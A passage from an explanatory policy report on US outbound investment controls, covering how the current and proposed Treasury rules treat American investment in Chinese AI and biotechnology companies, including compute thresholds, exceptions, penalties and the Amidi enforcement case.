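If the start-up sold office furniture when the Texan made the loan and moved into AI afterwards, only the conversion would be covered. If the final version of the proposed rule is similar to the draft and makes no exception for existing loans, she could be unable to take the shares even though she lent the money lawfully, because the conversion would be a new investment in an AI developer.

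### What the investor knew

An investor does not break the current rule if they could not have discovered that a deal was covered. The rule recognises three kinds of knowledge: actual knowledge of a fact, awareness that it is highly probable, and reason to know it. Export controls use the same standard, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Congress included all three in the Act, so this part of the test would change little.

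"Reason to know" does most of the work, because it prevents investors from protecting themselves by asking no questions. If an investor failed to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", the Treasury may treat that investor as having known whatever the inquiry would have revealed. The Treasury considers several kinds of evidence:

- what the investor and its lawyers asked the company
- what the company promised in the contract
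- what public sources and commercial databases showed, and whether it matched the company's answers
- whether the investor deliberately avoided finding out

Evasive answers and a refusal to give contractual promises are warning signs. A promise helps the investor but is not conclusive. If a start-up signs a statement that it does no AI work while its website advertises a robot-control model, an investor who relied on the signature alone would be in a weak position. The Treasury weighs all the circumstances, so no fixed set of checks guarantees that an investor is safe.

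An investor who learns only after closing of facts that would have brought the deal under the rules must notify the Treasury within 30 days of gaining actual knowledge, even if the deal would have been prohibited. The investor must also explain what they checked beforehand. The Treasury may still decide from the same facts that the investor knew before closing.

### Exceptions

The largest exception covers publicly traded securities, index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. An investor loses it by acquiring rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder, such as a seat on the board or the right to nominate a director. According to Davis Polk, the Treasury first took the view that a right to make shareholder proposals was enough to disqualify an investor. Many countries give that right to shareholders with 1% of the shares or even less, so large passive investors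 could have lost the exception without seeking any influence. After industry protests, the Treasury clarified that investors may hold a right to propose a director if all similar shareholders have it.

Limited partners fall outside the current rule if they commit no more than $2 million to a fund or get a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for covered deals.

Suppose a pension fund in Ohio wants to put $10 million into a Hong Kong venture fund whose managers plan to back Chinese AI start-ups. The commitment is too large for the first route, so the pension fund asks the managers to promise to leave its money out of any covered deal. If they refuse and the pension fund invests anyway, it has a covered transaction on the day the Hong Kong fund buys into a covered company. It could then have to report a deal it had no part in choosing, or could have made a prohibited one.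 A venture fund organised in Delaware would itself be a US person and would have to obey the rule directly.

Several narrower exceptions serve other purposes:

- Americans may buy out a Chinese owner completely, which ends the Chinese stake.
- Employees may accept shares or stock options as pay.
- Investors may honour certain commitments to provide capital that they made earlier.
- An American parent may make some transfers to its own foreign subsidiary.

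The Act's version of the last exception protects existing work more than new work. An American software firm could rely on it to keep funding what its Shanghai laboratory was doing before the new regulations took effect, but not to start the laboratory on a new covered technology. The Act also exempts routine financial services such as payment processing, underwriting and equity research, so a bank does not make a covered investment just by handling a client's transfer.

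The Associated Press reported that the proposed rule would generally cover only investments of at least $50,000. That minimum would exempt people who make very small investments, but it would exempt few venture deals.

### Why "screening" is a loose word

Officials do not examine each outbound investment before it goes ahead. Journalists and lawyers often imply that they do by calling the programme investment screening or, as Skadden does in its title, a "reverse CFIUS".

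CFIUS examines deals and can unwind them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S*. It can also allow a deal on conditions. CFIUS lists mitigation agreements, in which the parties promise to reduce a security risk, among the obligations it enforces. For instance, a foreign buyer might agree to keep an American company's customer data in the United States.

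An American investor in China cannot negotiate in the same way. If the deal is prohibited, the investor cannot save it by offering to give up a board seat. If the deal is notifiable, the investor may close it first and file a report up to 30 days later. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* calls this a "post-closing notification requirement". The report covers the parties, the transaction and the technology, and a senior officer must certify that it is complete and accurate. The Treasury can ask follow-up questions, which the investor must answer, but the deal does not need its approval.

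| | CFIUS | Outbound programme, current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the investment | Into the United States | Out of the United States |
| Who decides whether a deal may proceed | The government, for the deals it reviews | The investor, by applying the rule |
| Conditions on a risky deal | The parties can negotiate them | No negotiation |
| When the government learns of a reported deal | Often before closing | Usually after closing |

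The programme allows one form of case-by-case decision. An investor can ask the Treasury Secretary to exempt a deal from either the prohibition or the duty to report because the deal is in the national interest. The Secretary decides in consultation with other agencies. Under the Act, the Secretary may also exempt whole categories of transaction on the same ground.

The Act's non-binding advisory opinions would make the programme slightly more like a review. An investor who received a favourable opinion would have good evidence of having inquired carefully, but would not have formal clearance.

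This design lets investors move quickly and spares officials from studying deals that raise no concern. But when investors are unsure whether the rules cover a deal, they may abandon a lawful one because a wrong guess could bring a penalty. Vaguer tests would make this more common. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that the proposed rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk".

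### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty for a violation of the current rule is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties*. The fixed amount applies to any deal below $188,850, so small deals have the highest maximum relative to their size. An investor who put $5 million into a prohibited company could be fined up to $10 million.

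The fixed amount normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data for October 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told federal agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

Wilful violations are crimes. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile allow a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison for an individual, or both. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake.

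Officials do not have to punish every violation. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists factors that affect a penalty, including the harm to national security, whether the violation was careless or deliberate, how senior the responsible staff were, and what the company did to correct it. Investors who promptly report their own violations can expect more lenient treatment. However, a disclosure generally does not count as voluntary if a third party has already told the government, or if an employee made it without senior management's authority.

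### The Amidi case

The Treasury has announced one penalty under these provisions, against Amidi, LLC, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that a Chinese fund that was Amidi's subsidiary invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI and robotics. The fund invested on 19 April 2025, less than four months after the current rule took effect, and Amidi did not notify the Treasury.

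The table takes the deal through each question. The last column is hypothetical, since the proposed rule would not apply to past deals.

| Question | Current rule | If the proposed rule had applied |
|---|---|---|
| US person or controlled foreign entity? | Yes: Amidi is a US person and controlled the fund | Yes |
| Tie to a country of concern? | Yes: Noematrix is a Chinese company | Yes |
| Covered kind of deal? | Yes: the fund invested in the company | Yes |
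| Knowledge? | Yes: AI and robotics are the company's main business, so an investor had reason to know | Yes |
| Exception? | No: the company was private, and the rule has no general minimum | No: the investment exceeded $50,000 |
| Class of deal | Notifiable | Prohibited, because Noematrix develops AI systems |

Amidi's fund could therefore legally make the investment. The violation was the failure to file a report, which was due by 19 May 2025 if the deal closed on the date the Treasury gave. Under the proposed rule, the same investment would be unlawful even if reported.

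The Treasury issued the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*. The legal maximum was the fixed amount of $377,700, because that was higher than twice the value of the investment ($184,956). Amidi paid a little over half of the maximum, which was more than twice what its fund had invested.

The Treasury found the deal through its own market monitoring, which probably weakened any claim by Amidi to credit for voluntary disclosure. Amidi's experience as an investor may also have counted against it, since the guidance lists sophistication as a relevant factor. But with no second case for comparison, nobody outside the Treasury can say how much either factor affected the penalty, or whether half the maximum is normal for a missing report.

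The case shows that officials will pursue a small investment by a foreign subsidiary. It also fits the theory that American expertise matters more than American money. The money came from a Chinese fund, and the current rule applied because an American company controlled the fund.

### Notifications and resources

The US Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or about five a month. All concerned semiconductors or AI. This is expected because quantum technology has no notifiable class, according to Squire Patton Boggs' summary of the rule, so an investor who obeyed the rule would normally have no quantum deal to report.

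The number of notifications is a poor measure of the rules' success. A low number could mean that the rules deterred investors or that investors ignored them. It does not include prohibited deals that investors abandoned, or notifiable ones that they failed to report. The Treasury says it has also been watching investments that were "either potentially prohibited or not notified", so it evidently suspects that the reports are incomplete. It has not said how many such deals there are.

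Comparing the notifications with deals from earlier years reveals little about whether investment changed, because the two counts cover different things. The Georgetown researchers found 401 deals in Chinese AI with an American investor from 2015 to 2021, or about 57 a year, and the notifications arrived at almost exactly the same annual rate. But the earlier count included every kind of AI deal, while the notifications include semiconductors and leave out prohibited AI deals. Several American investors in one company may also each file a report, so 100 notifications could represent fewer than 100 deals.

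The reports are more useful for informing officials, who can learn from them who is investing, in what and on what terms, including in private deals that commercial databases may miss. Under the proposed rule, the Treasury would lose most of this information about AI. It would gain some reports from American executives at foreign companies, mainly about semiconductors and the other technologies in which some deals would still be notifiable.

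The Act authorises $150 million a year and the hiring of extra staff. Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities* calls the sum "staggering" and takes it as a sign that the Treasury plans serious enforcement. At the present workload, it comes to more than $2 million for each notification. Processing forms could not cost that much, so most of the money would presumably go towards finding unreported deals and preparing for the wider rule.

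However, the sum is only a ceiling. It shows how large a programme Congress was willing to consider, but does not show how many investigators the Treasury has at work.

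## What counts as a restricted AI system

If a company is Chinese and the deal is of a covered kind, whether the investment is restricted depends on what the company makes. For AI, the current rule's restrictions depend on the purpose of the company's system and the amount of computation used to train it. Under the proposed rule, they would depend only on whether the company develops any AI system.

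The current rule, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury published in final form in November 2024, already defines an AI system very broadly. The term covers any machine-based system that is given goals by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. It also covers any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system. A spam filter therefore fits the definition, and so does an email program that contains one.

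The current rule covers an AI system only if it has a listed use or took more than a set amount of computation to train.

| What the Chinese company develops | Class under the current rule |
|---|---|
| An AI system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for such use | Prohibited |
| An AI system designed for one of those uses, but not exclusively | Notifiable |
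| An AI system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, using mainly biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Any other AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notifiable |

A system that meets several of these conditions falls into the strictest class that applies.

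### The end-use test

The rule's examples of military use include weapons targeting, combat simulation, military decision-making and the maintenance of combat systems. Its examples of surveillance features include location tracking, image recognition and the mining of text or audio. Companies feared that any product with such a feature would count as a surveillance system, so the Treasury reworded the draft to make clear that the list is only illustrative. A photo-sorting app, for example, does not count as a surveillance system just because it recognises faces.

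"Designed" and "intended" have different meanings here. Suppose a company in Shenzhen writes software that steers drones. If it plans to sell the software to the army, American investment is prohibited, even if farmers will also use it. If it designed the software for possible military use as well as civilian use, but has no plan to supply the army, the investment is notifiable. If it intends the software only for crop spraying, the investment is probably still notifiable, because a drone is arguably a robot.

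The Treasury conceded that investors would find design intent hard to establish in young companies. It suggested looking at who funds the developer, who its customers are, how it has customised the model, what data it trained the model on and what it measures in testing. One commenter proposed a simpler test covering any system that "may be used" for a listed purpose, but the Treasury kept the test based on design intent. An army may use almost any capable model, so the simpler test would have removed most of the limits on the rule.

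The four other listed uses have no general exception for civilian products. Penetration testing means attacking a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and digital forensics means recovering evidence from devices. Commenters asked the Treasury to separate defensive cybersecurity from offensive tools. The Treasury responded only with a narrow exception for companies that adapt someone else's model for their own internal use.

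The robot category is even wider and, as worded, includes a company that makes self-steering vacuum cleaners. The Treasury considered exempting robots used in patient care or those with little autonomy, but decided that exceptions for medicine or cars would leave officials with less information about technology that has both civilian and military uses. That is a reasonable argument for a reporting duty, which lets the vacuum-cleaner deal go ahead, but it would be a weaker argument for a ban.

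### The training-compute test

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, depends on the model's size and on how much data it learns from. A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

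training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its DeepSeek-V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. The calculation uses the active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic for that token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

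This is 33 times the notification threshold but a third of the general prohibition threshold, so an investment in the developer would be notifiable based on compute alone. An investor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the investment was prohibited.

Chinese models have grown since then, but at least one prominent model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, is still below the threshold. Zhipu released it in February 2026 and reported that it has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens.

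| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Class on compute alone, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable |

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. The current rule prohibits an otherwise notifiable deal with a listed company, so the compute figure alone does not determine whether a deal with Zhipu is prohibited.

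The notification threshold of 10²³ operations covers much smaller models. A model with 7 billion parameters exceeds it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The Treasury chose the threshold after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover, and described it as the lower end of large-scale AI.

The prohibition threshold was more contentious. The 2024 draft offered 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as options. Several commenters wanted the highest, arguing that it would target the most dangerous systems and match the threshold in President Biden's separate executive order on AI. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury chose 10²⁵, saying that its prohibition thresholds covered a number of models from China with implications for national security.

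General language models are usually much larger than models trained on DNA or protein sequences, so a single limit of 10²⁵ operations would miss most of these biological models. A protein model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, which makes it notifiable. With twice as many tokens, it would exceed 10²⁴ and fall into the prohibited class. The rule sets no percentage for when a model is "primarily" biological. One commenter wanted these models to be subject only to reporting, arguing that the relationship between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive, but the Treasury kept the prohibition.

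### Why the threshold lost its grip

DeepSeek-V3, released a week before the current rule took effect, exposed a weakness in the 10²⁵ threshold. Earlier in 2024, Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's technical report showed V3's base model ahead of Meta's on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the compute. If a Chinese company had built the Llama model, the current rule would have prohibited American investment in that company, while investment in DeepSeek only had to be reported.

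With such efficiency gains, a fixed threshold gradually lets through more capable systems. More of a model's ability also now comes from training that the simple estimate leaves out. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental model it described in January 2025, by training V3's base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

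Later training did not change the number of tokens in V3's original training run. The current rule's wording covers all training, so an investor should add the operations from later training to the total, but developers often publish less about them. The threshold does not count the operations a finished model performs when it answers a question, even though longer answers can make up for a smaller training run.

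Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also weakens the test. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the developer repeating the work. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared using R1, its main reasoning model. The trained model scored 72.6% on the same contest. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the open model, it reached only 47%. The current rule counts the operations used to train a company's own system, and nothing in its text adds those used to train the stronger model.

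How well a threshold works depends on the figures available. The estimates for V3 and GLM-5 are possible because the developers published token counts. Without those, an outsider can try to estimate the total from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. But a developer may not disclose how many chips it used or for how long. A prospective investor can ask, though commenters warned the Treasury in 2024 that Chinese regulations or privacy concerns could prevent a company from answering.

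These problems weaken the prohibition threshold much more than the notification threshold, which still covers both V3 and GLM-5 by a wide margin. The Treasury could also have lowered the prohibition threshold, since the current rule requires periodic reviews of the compute thresholds. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered both models, but a model with 70 billion parameters reaches that level after training on only 2.4 trillion tokens. As computing gets cheaper, a lower threshold would cover more companies with no unusual capabilities, while distillation would still allow some capable models to stay below it.

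### The proposed definition and the "super intelligence" label

The proposed rule would drop both tests. It would prohibit American investment in any covered company that develops an "SI system", according to WilmerHale. Rhodium Group describes the definition as including anything that runs on a model, even agent software (programs that use a model to carry out tasks).

The current definition already includes hardware and software that run partly on a model. The proposed rule would change the definition's legal effect. At present, developing a system that meets the definition has consequences for a company's American investors only if the system also meets one of the two tests. Under the proposed rule, meeting the definition would be enough for a ban on investment.

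The proposed rule uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean ordinary AI. In AI research, superintelligence normally means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Associated Press calls "super intelligence" President Trump's favoured term, and *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* links it to an executive order that rebranded AI. Even the Treasury's announcement, republished as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence systems" when it lists the sectors that Congress named.

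The ban would apply even to a small model that spots faulty bottle caps on a production line. Investors who took the label literally could wrongly think that the ban applied only to the most powerful models.

### Four companies under the two rules

Under the current rule, developing an AI system includes every stage before serial production, such as design research, prototype testing and "substantive modification" of an existing system. A company that builds a product around another firm's model develops an AI system only if it does this kind of work on the model itself.

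The US Treasury says the proposed rule incorporates certain current definitions where they are consistent with the COINS Act. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that "develop" would keep its current meaning, including the requirement to work on the model.

| Chinese company | Current rule | Proposed rule, on that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid-robot maker that trains its own control model | Notifiable, or prohibited if it intends military use | Prohibited |
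| A carmaker that develops its own driver assistance | Probably notifiable | Prohibited |
| A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 and sells the result | Probably notifiable | Prohibited if the changes are substantive |
| A shop that only uses a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered |

The robot maker is the simplest case. Its model controls a robot, so the current rule requires a report however little compute went into the model. Amidi's $200,000 penalty concerned an unreported investment in a company that develops AI and robotics. A factory that assembles robots and installs another firm's model without changing it would not be developing an AI system.

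The carmaker is harder to classify under the current rule, because the Treasury did not say whether a car is a "robotic system". Rhodium considers the lack of a definition a critical omission. But the Treasury refused to exempt automotive uses, which suggests that it expected some cars to qualify, so a careful investor would file a report.

The proposed rule would prohibit an American fund from buying a private stake in a Chinese carmaker whose lane-keeping software runs on an AI model. Such software fits the definition of a restricted AI system even if it needs constant human supervision. The prohibition would apply to the whole company, so the fund could not invest to profit from the carmaker's batteries, even if only a few dozen of its engineers worked on driver assistance.

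Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A company in Chengdu might fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 to summarise patients' records and sell the software to hospitals. The company may use very little compute itself, but the current rule applies its threshold to the system, and the finished system's training includes the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train V3. If the fine-tuning is a substantive modification, the natural reading of the rule is that an investment in the company is notifiable.

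A hospital that fine-tuned the same model only for its own staff would fall under an exception in the current rule. It covers internal, non-commercial use, but not use for military, intelligence or surveillance purposes, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. If the final version of the proposed rule has no similar exception, the hospital could count as an AI developer.

Using a chatbot to answer customers does not make a business a developer. If the shop's owner pays a programmer to connect the chatbot to the stock records so that it can reorder goods automatically, the shop still develops no AI system under the current rule, because nobody has altered the model. But the proposed rule, as Rhodium describes it, includes agent software, and the shop has arguably built some. Unless the final rule requires work on the model itself, a ban could cover the shop and many other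 businesses with similar projects.

### The dispute over breadth

In 2024, the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it. In the final text of the current rule, it estimated that sector-wide coverage would have a "significantly greater" economic impact than a rule based on specific activities. It said it had tailored the tests to avoid systems with purely commercial or civilian uses and no potential consequences for national security. Two years later, it proposed a similar sector-wide approach.

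The COINS Act left the technical thresholds to the Treasury, so Congress did not force the change. The record of V3 and R1 supports Rhodium's view that no single benchmark can keep up with AI. Instead of having no benchmark, the Treasury could combine several measures or test what a model can do. In 2024, the department expected that better benchmarks for AI capabilities might become available.

A broad ban has practical advantages. Investors would no longer have to estimate training compute or guess at a founder's intentions. Developers could not attract American money by stopping a training run just below 10²⁵ operations, or by taking the money for a civilian product and later turning to military work. The ban would be easiest to apply to companies whose main business is AI, and harder to apply to the many companies that build a little software on top of someone else's model. The number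 of those companies is likely to grow as AI spreads.

Comments on the proposed rule close on 7 December 2026. The 2024 consultation produced several arguments against a broad AI rule. One commenter wanted to protect American cooperation with China in healthcare, education and agriculture. Another proposed a licensing system for companies that could show their AI would not reach military, intelligence or surveillance users, and a published list of applications open to investment regardless of compute.

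The Treasury rejected both ideas. It argued that individual reviews would take too much time and money, and would rarely end in approval because the systems above its thresholds had potential military uses. Those arguments made sense for a rule with thresholds but are less convincing for one without them, because far more of the applicants would be companies like the seller of hospital software.

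USCBC (2024), a comment from the US-China Business Council, urged the government to "act with restraint" in any later expansion and warned against copying China's own controls on overseas investment, which cover "a loosely defined range of sensitive areas". The council represents American companies that do business with China and has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but its point about definitions applies directly to the proposed rule. The broader the definition of AI, the more investors have to rely on the Treasury's interpretation of words such as "develop".

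A middle course would prohibit investment based on military use, capability and blacklists, and require investors to report investments in other AI developers. Reporting is fairly cheap. When the Treasury issued the current rule, it assumed 318 notifications a year at a total cost of $3.5 million to $8.3 million, or roughly $11,000 to $26,000 each. That is a large cost for a $90,000 investment but a small one for a $10 million round. Investors have filed less than a fifth of the notifications the Treasury assumed.

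Reports would also show officials which harmless companies a ban would cover. Craig Singleton, quoted by the Associated Press, defended the proposed rule as a signal that Washington "is tracking where U.S. capital is flowing". Washington can track AI investment better with a reporting requirement than with a ban.

The weakness of this middle course is that officials usually receive reports after a deal has closed. If the company is later found to have a dangerous capability, they can prohibit the next investment but cannot take back the advice it has already received. That risk justifies banning investment in developers of powerful general-purpose models, whose later uses are hard to predict, but it is a poor reason to ban investment in a company whose only AI product summarises medical records.

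## What counts as restricted biotechnology

The current rule covers biotechnology only through AI models trained mainly on biological data, so an American fund can buy a third of a Shanghai vaccine company without notifying the Treasury if the company develops no AI. Congress did not list biotechnology in the COINS Act. The Treasury has the power to add technologies, and it proposes to add biotechnology and prohibit investment in every biotechnology activity it lists.

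### The proposed list

WilmerHale's account includes most of the proposed list, which begins with companies that develop, engineer or use a "biological system", or any component of one, to "modify, enhance, produce or control" one of five kinds of product. In ordinary language, a vat of engineered yeast is a biological system and an enzyme taken from the yeast is a component. The other items cover devices, equipment and software. MichBio's *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*, a notice from a Michigan trade association, lists sequencing, bioinformatics and laboratory automation among them.

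One of these activities would be enough to bring a Chinese company under the ban. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Proposed item | Example of a Chinese company it would probably cover | Technical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted agents and toxins | A maker of wrinkle injections that grows bacteria to produce botulinum toxin | Existing US lists for known agents; none for "novel" ones |
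| Energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants | A company whose engineered yeast makes an ingredient of rocket fuel | None |
| Novel or high-performance functional materials | A company whose bacteria seal cracks in concrete | The material must be new or better in some way, with no measure of how much |
| Pharmaceutical compounds and their delivery mechanisms | A maker of generic insulin | None |
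| Biofuels | A distillery that ferments maize into fuel ethanol | None |
| Brain-computer interfaces and their software | A maker of headbands that let players steer a video game with brain signals | None |
| Biomanufacturing equipment | A builder of large closed fermenters | Entries on the Commerce Department's export control list |
| Sequencing, bioinformatics and laboratory automation | A maker of machines that read DNA, or of robots that fill test tubes | MichBio mentions none |

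An investor can look up known agents and toxins, because the proposed rule refers to official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins and to the lists of goods under export control. However, these lists do not distinguish between reasons for making a substance. Botulinum toxin, for example, is dangerous in tiny amounts but is also used in even smaller amounts to reduce forehead wrinkles.

The same item also covers "novel" agents that could cause disease, spoil food or supplies, or damage the environment, and no one can list those in advance. Read literally, it might cover a start-up whose engineered bacteria digest plastic waste, because the bacteria cause a material to deteriorate.

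The equipment item is narrower. One of the export control entries it refers to covers closed fermenters that hold at least 20 litres. If the item is limited to equipment in those entries, as its wording suggests, it would not cover a company that makes small glass vessels for school laboratories.

The pharmaceutical item has no such limit. It covers small molecules, polymers, vaccines, blood products, allergenics, cell and gene therapies, antibodies and other therapeutic proteins, and a drug does not have to be new or advanced. A Chinese company that started making human insulin with engineered bacteria next year, a process manufacturers have used since the early 1980s, would fall under the same ban as the developer of an experimental gene therapy.

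The item applies less clearly to ordinary pills. Most pills contain small molecules, simple compounds that chemists can often make without living cells. Suppose a company in Hangzhou makes a heart drug entirely by chemical synthesis and tests it on mice. The mice are biological systems, but the company uses them to test the drug, not to produce or modify it, so on a literal reading the item does not cover the company's work. The item would cover that work if the company replaced one chemical step with an enzyme.

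A ban on investing in a drug company should not depend on such a detail, and the Treasury's mention of small molecules suggests that it did not mean to leave out most pill makers. MichBio reports that the Treasury has asked for comments on how to define a biological system. Biofuels raise the same problem. The ethanol distillery uses yeast, but a plant that chemically turns old cooking oil into diesel may use no biological system.

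### Which risks support which items

The Treasury gave four reasons for adding biotechnology, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rules Add Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026):

- the proliferation of biological weapons
- the development of brain-computer interfaces
- harm to the security of American supply chains
- the ability of countries of concern to make their own advanced technologies with military, intelligence and mass-surveillance uses

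The weapons risk clearly supports the item on agents and toxins. It also supports restrictions on some equipment, since a fermenter that grows cultures for a vaccine can grow a pathogen too. The risk is a weaker reason to restrict sequencing machines and laboratory robots, because hospitals and universities use them every day, though they could also help a weapons programme.

The second reason is a technology, the brain-computer interface, rather than a harm. These interfaces turn brain signals into commands for a machine, and some can also send signals back to the brain. An army might want soldiers to control drones this way, but the fourth reason covers military uses. The proposed item has no test of military use and includes devices worn outside the skull, so it would cover a company whose only product helps paralysed patients type.

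The fourth reason applies to explosives, propellants and some functional materials, such as protective coatings or a cement that bacteria produce on site. It also applies to sequencing, because a government can use genetic data to identify and track people. In 2023 the Commerce Department put three units of BGI, a Chinese sequencing company, on its Entity List, citing the risk that their genetic analysis would contribute to state surveillance. Biofuel is harder to justify on this ground, because an air force that can fly on it can also fly on ordinary kerosene.

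These reasons barely apply to a new treatment for kidney disease. The main argument for covering ordinary drug development is that if Americans came to depend on Chinese medicines, Beijing could threaten to withhold them in a crisis. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, contends that China has funded the industry to control the world's drug supplies, according to AsiaOne's *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026). Some opponents of the Treasury's draft share the worry. Gerrish (2026), a former US trade official who considers the draft much too broad, warns in *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right* that China could use a lead in biotechnology as leverage.

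An investment ban could reduce dependence only indirectly. The proposed rule would stop Americans from owning private companies that make Chinese antibiotics, but American hospitals could still buy the drugs. Dependence would fall only if the loss of American investors held those companies back and producers elsewhere took their place.

Gerrish expects the opposite effect. He argues that when Americans buy or partner with Chinese start-ups, the drugs enter the American system and are more likely to be made in American factories. His argument concerns experimental drugs, on which few patients yet depend. The argument about supply-chain leverage is strongest for established medicines that China already makes in bulk. It is weakest for many of the deals that the ban would stop, because much of the investment now in doubt is in experimental drugs.

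The Treasury also has a legal difficulty, because any technology it adds must enable military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and dependence on foreign medicine is none of these. The Treasury could answer that an army with a vaccine against a pathogen can use that pathogen at less risk to its own troops, and that a factory making therapeutic proteins could switch to making toxins. These are fair arguments for covering some vaccines and some factories, but they do not easily justify covering every drug. Commenters who want a narrower pharmaceutical item can therefore cite the statute as well as the economic cost.

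### How the ban would treat common drug deals

Western drugmakers have invested tens of billions of dollars in Chinese biotechnology companies, according to *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026). Whether the proposed rule would allow similar deals depends heavily on their legal form, because the programme restricts investments and joint ventures but not ordinary purchases. The table shows how the proposed rule would apply to an unlisted Chinese drug developer.

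| Deal | Likely treatment under the proposed rule | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for cash and royalties | Allowed | Whether sharing costs or profits makes it a joint venture |
| Licence plus shares in the Chinese company | Share purchase prohibited | Whether the licence can go ahead separately |
| Licence paid for partly in the American company's own shares | Probably allowed | Whether the Chinese company gains control |
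| New offshore company built around Chinese drugs ("NewCo") | Depends on its owners, managers and founders | Whether a minority Chinese stake is safe |
| Stake in a Cayman-registered company with its laboratories in China | Prohibited | Where a company that outsources its research does most of its work |
| American drugmaker's new laboratory in Shanghai | Prohibited | Few, if it develops drugs with biological systems |
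| American drugmaker's existing laboratory in Shanghai | Current work probably allowed | What counts as new work |

#### Licences

In a plain licence, a Chinese company sells the right to develop and market a drug outside China but sells no shares in itself. The American buyer usually pays a sum at signing, more when the drug passes agreed stages, and a percentage of sales. Such licences would generally fall outside the proposed rule, according to an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reported by MichBio. Industry insiders interviewed for Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact as Proposed US Curbs Cloud Equity* (2026) also expect little change for such deals.

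Under this distinction, an American drugmaker could pay a Chinese company $500 million to license a cancer drug, but an American fund could not pay $1 million for a small private stake in the same company. The licence would give the company far more money to spend on research. It might also bring intangible benefits, since a contract with a famous drugmaker is a mark of quality and the two companies' scientists may work together on trials. If American money and reputation are the danger, it is hard to see why only the fund's deal should be unlawful.

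Some licences involve more than a sale of rights. MichBio warns that the proposed rule could apply to a collaboration with shared capital, assets or profits. For example, an American and a Chinese company might agree to split the cost of a trial and divide the American profits equally. Even if they never set up a company together, the arrangement looks more like a joint venture than a royalty does.

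When a licensing deal includes shares, the rules that apply depend on which company receives them. If the American company buys shares in the Chinese one as part of the deal, it makes an outbound investment that the proposed rule would prohibit. If it instead pays for the licence with its own shares, the Chinese company acquires a stake in an American business. CFIUS might review that inbound investment, but the outbound programme would probably not apply unless the Chinese side gained enough ownership or control to make the American company a covered foreign person.

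Gerrish argues against the proposal using a 2022 deal in which Merck licensed an experimental cancer drug from China's Kelun-Biotech and agreed to provide funding. The proposed rule would allow a licence like this one, but whether it would allow the funding depends on what Merck received in return.

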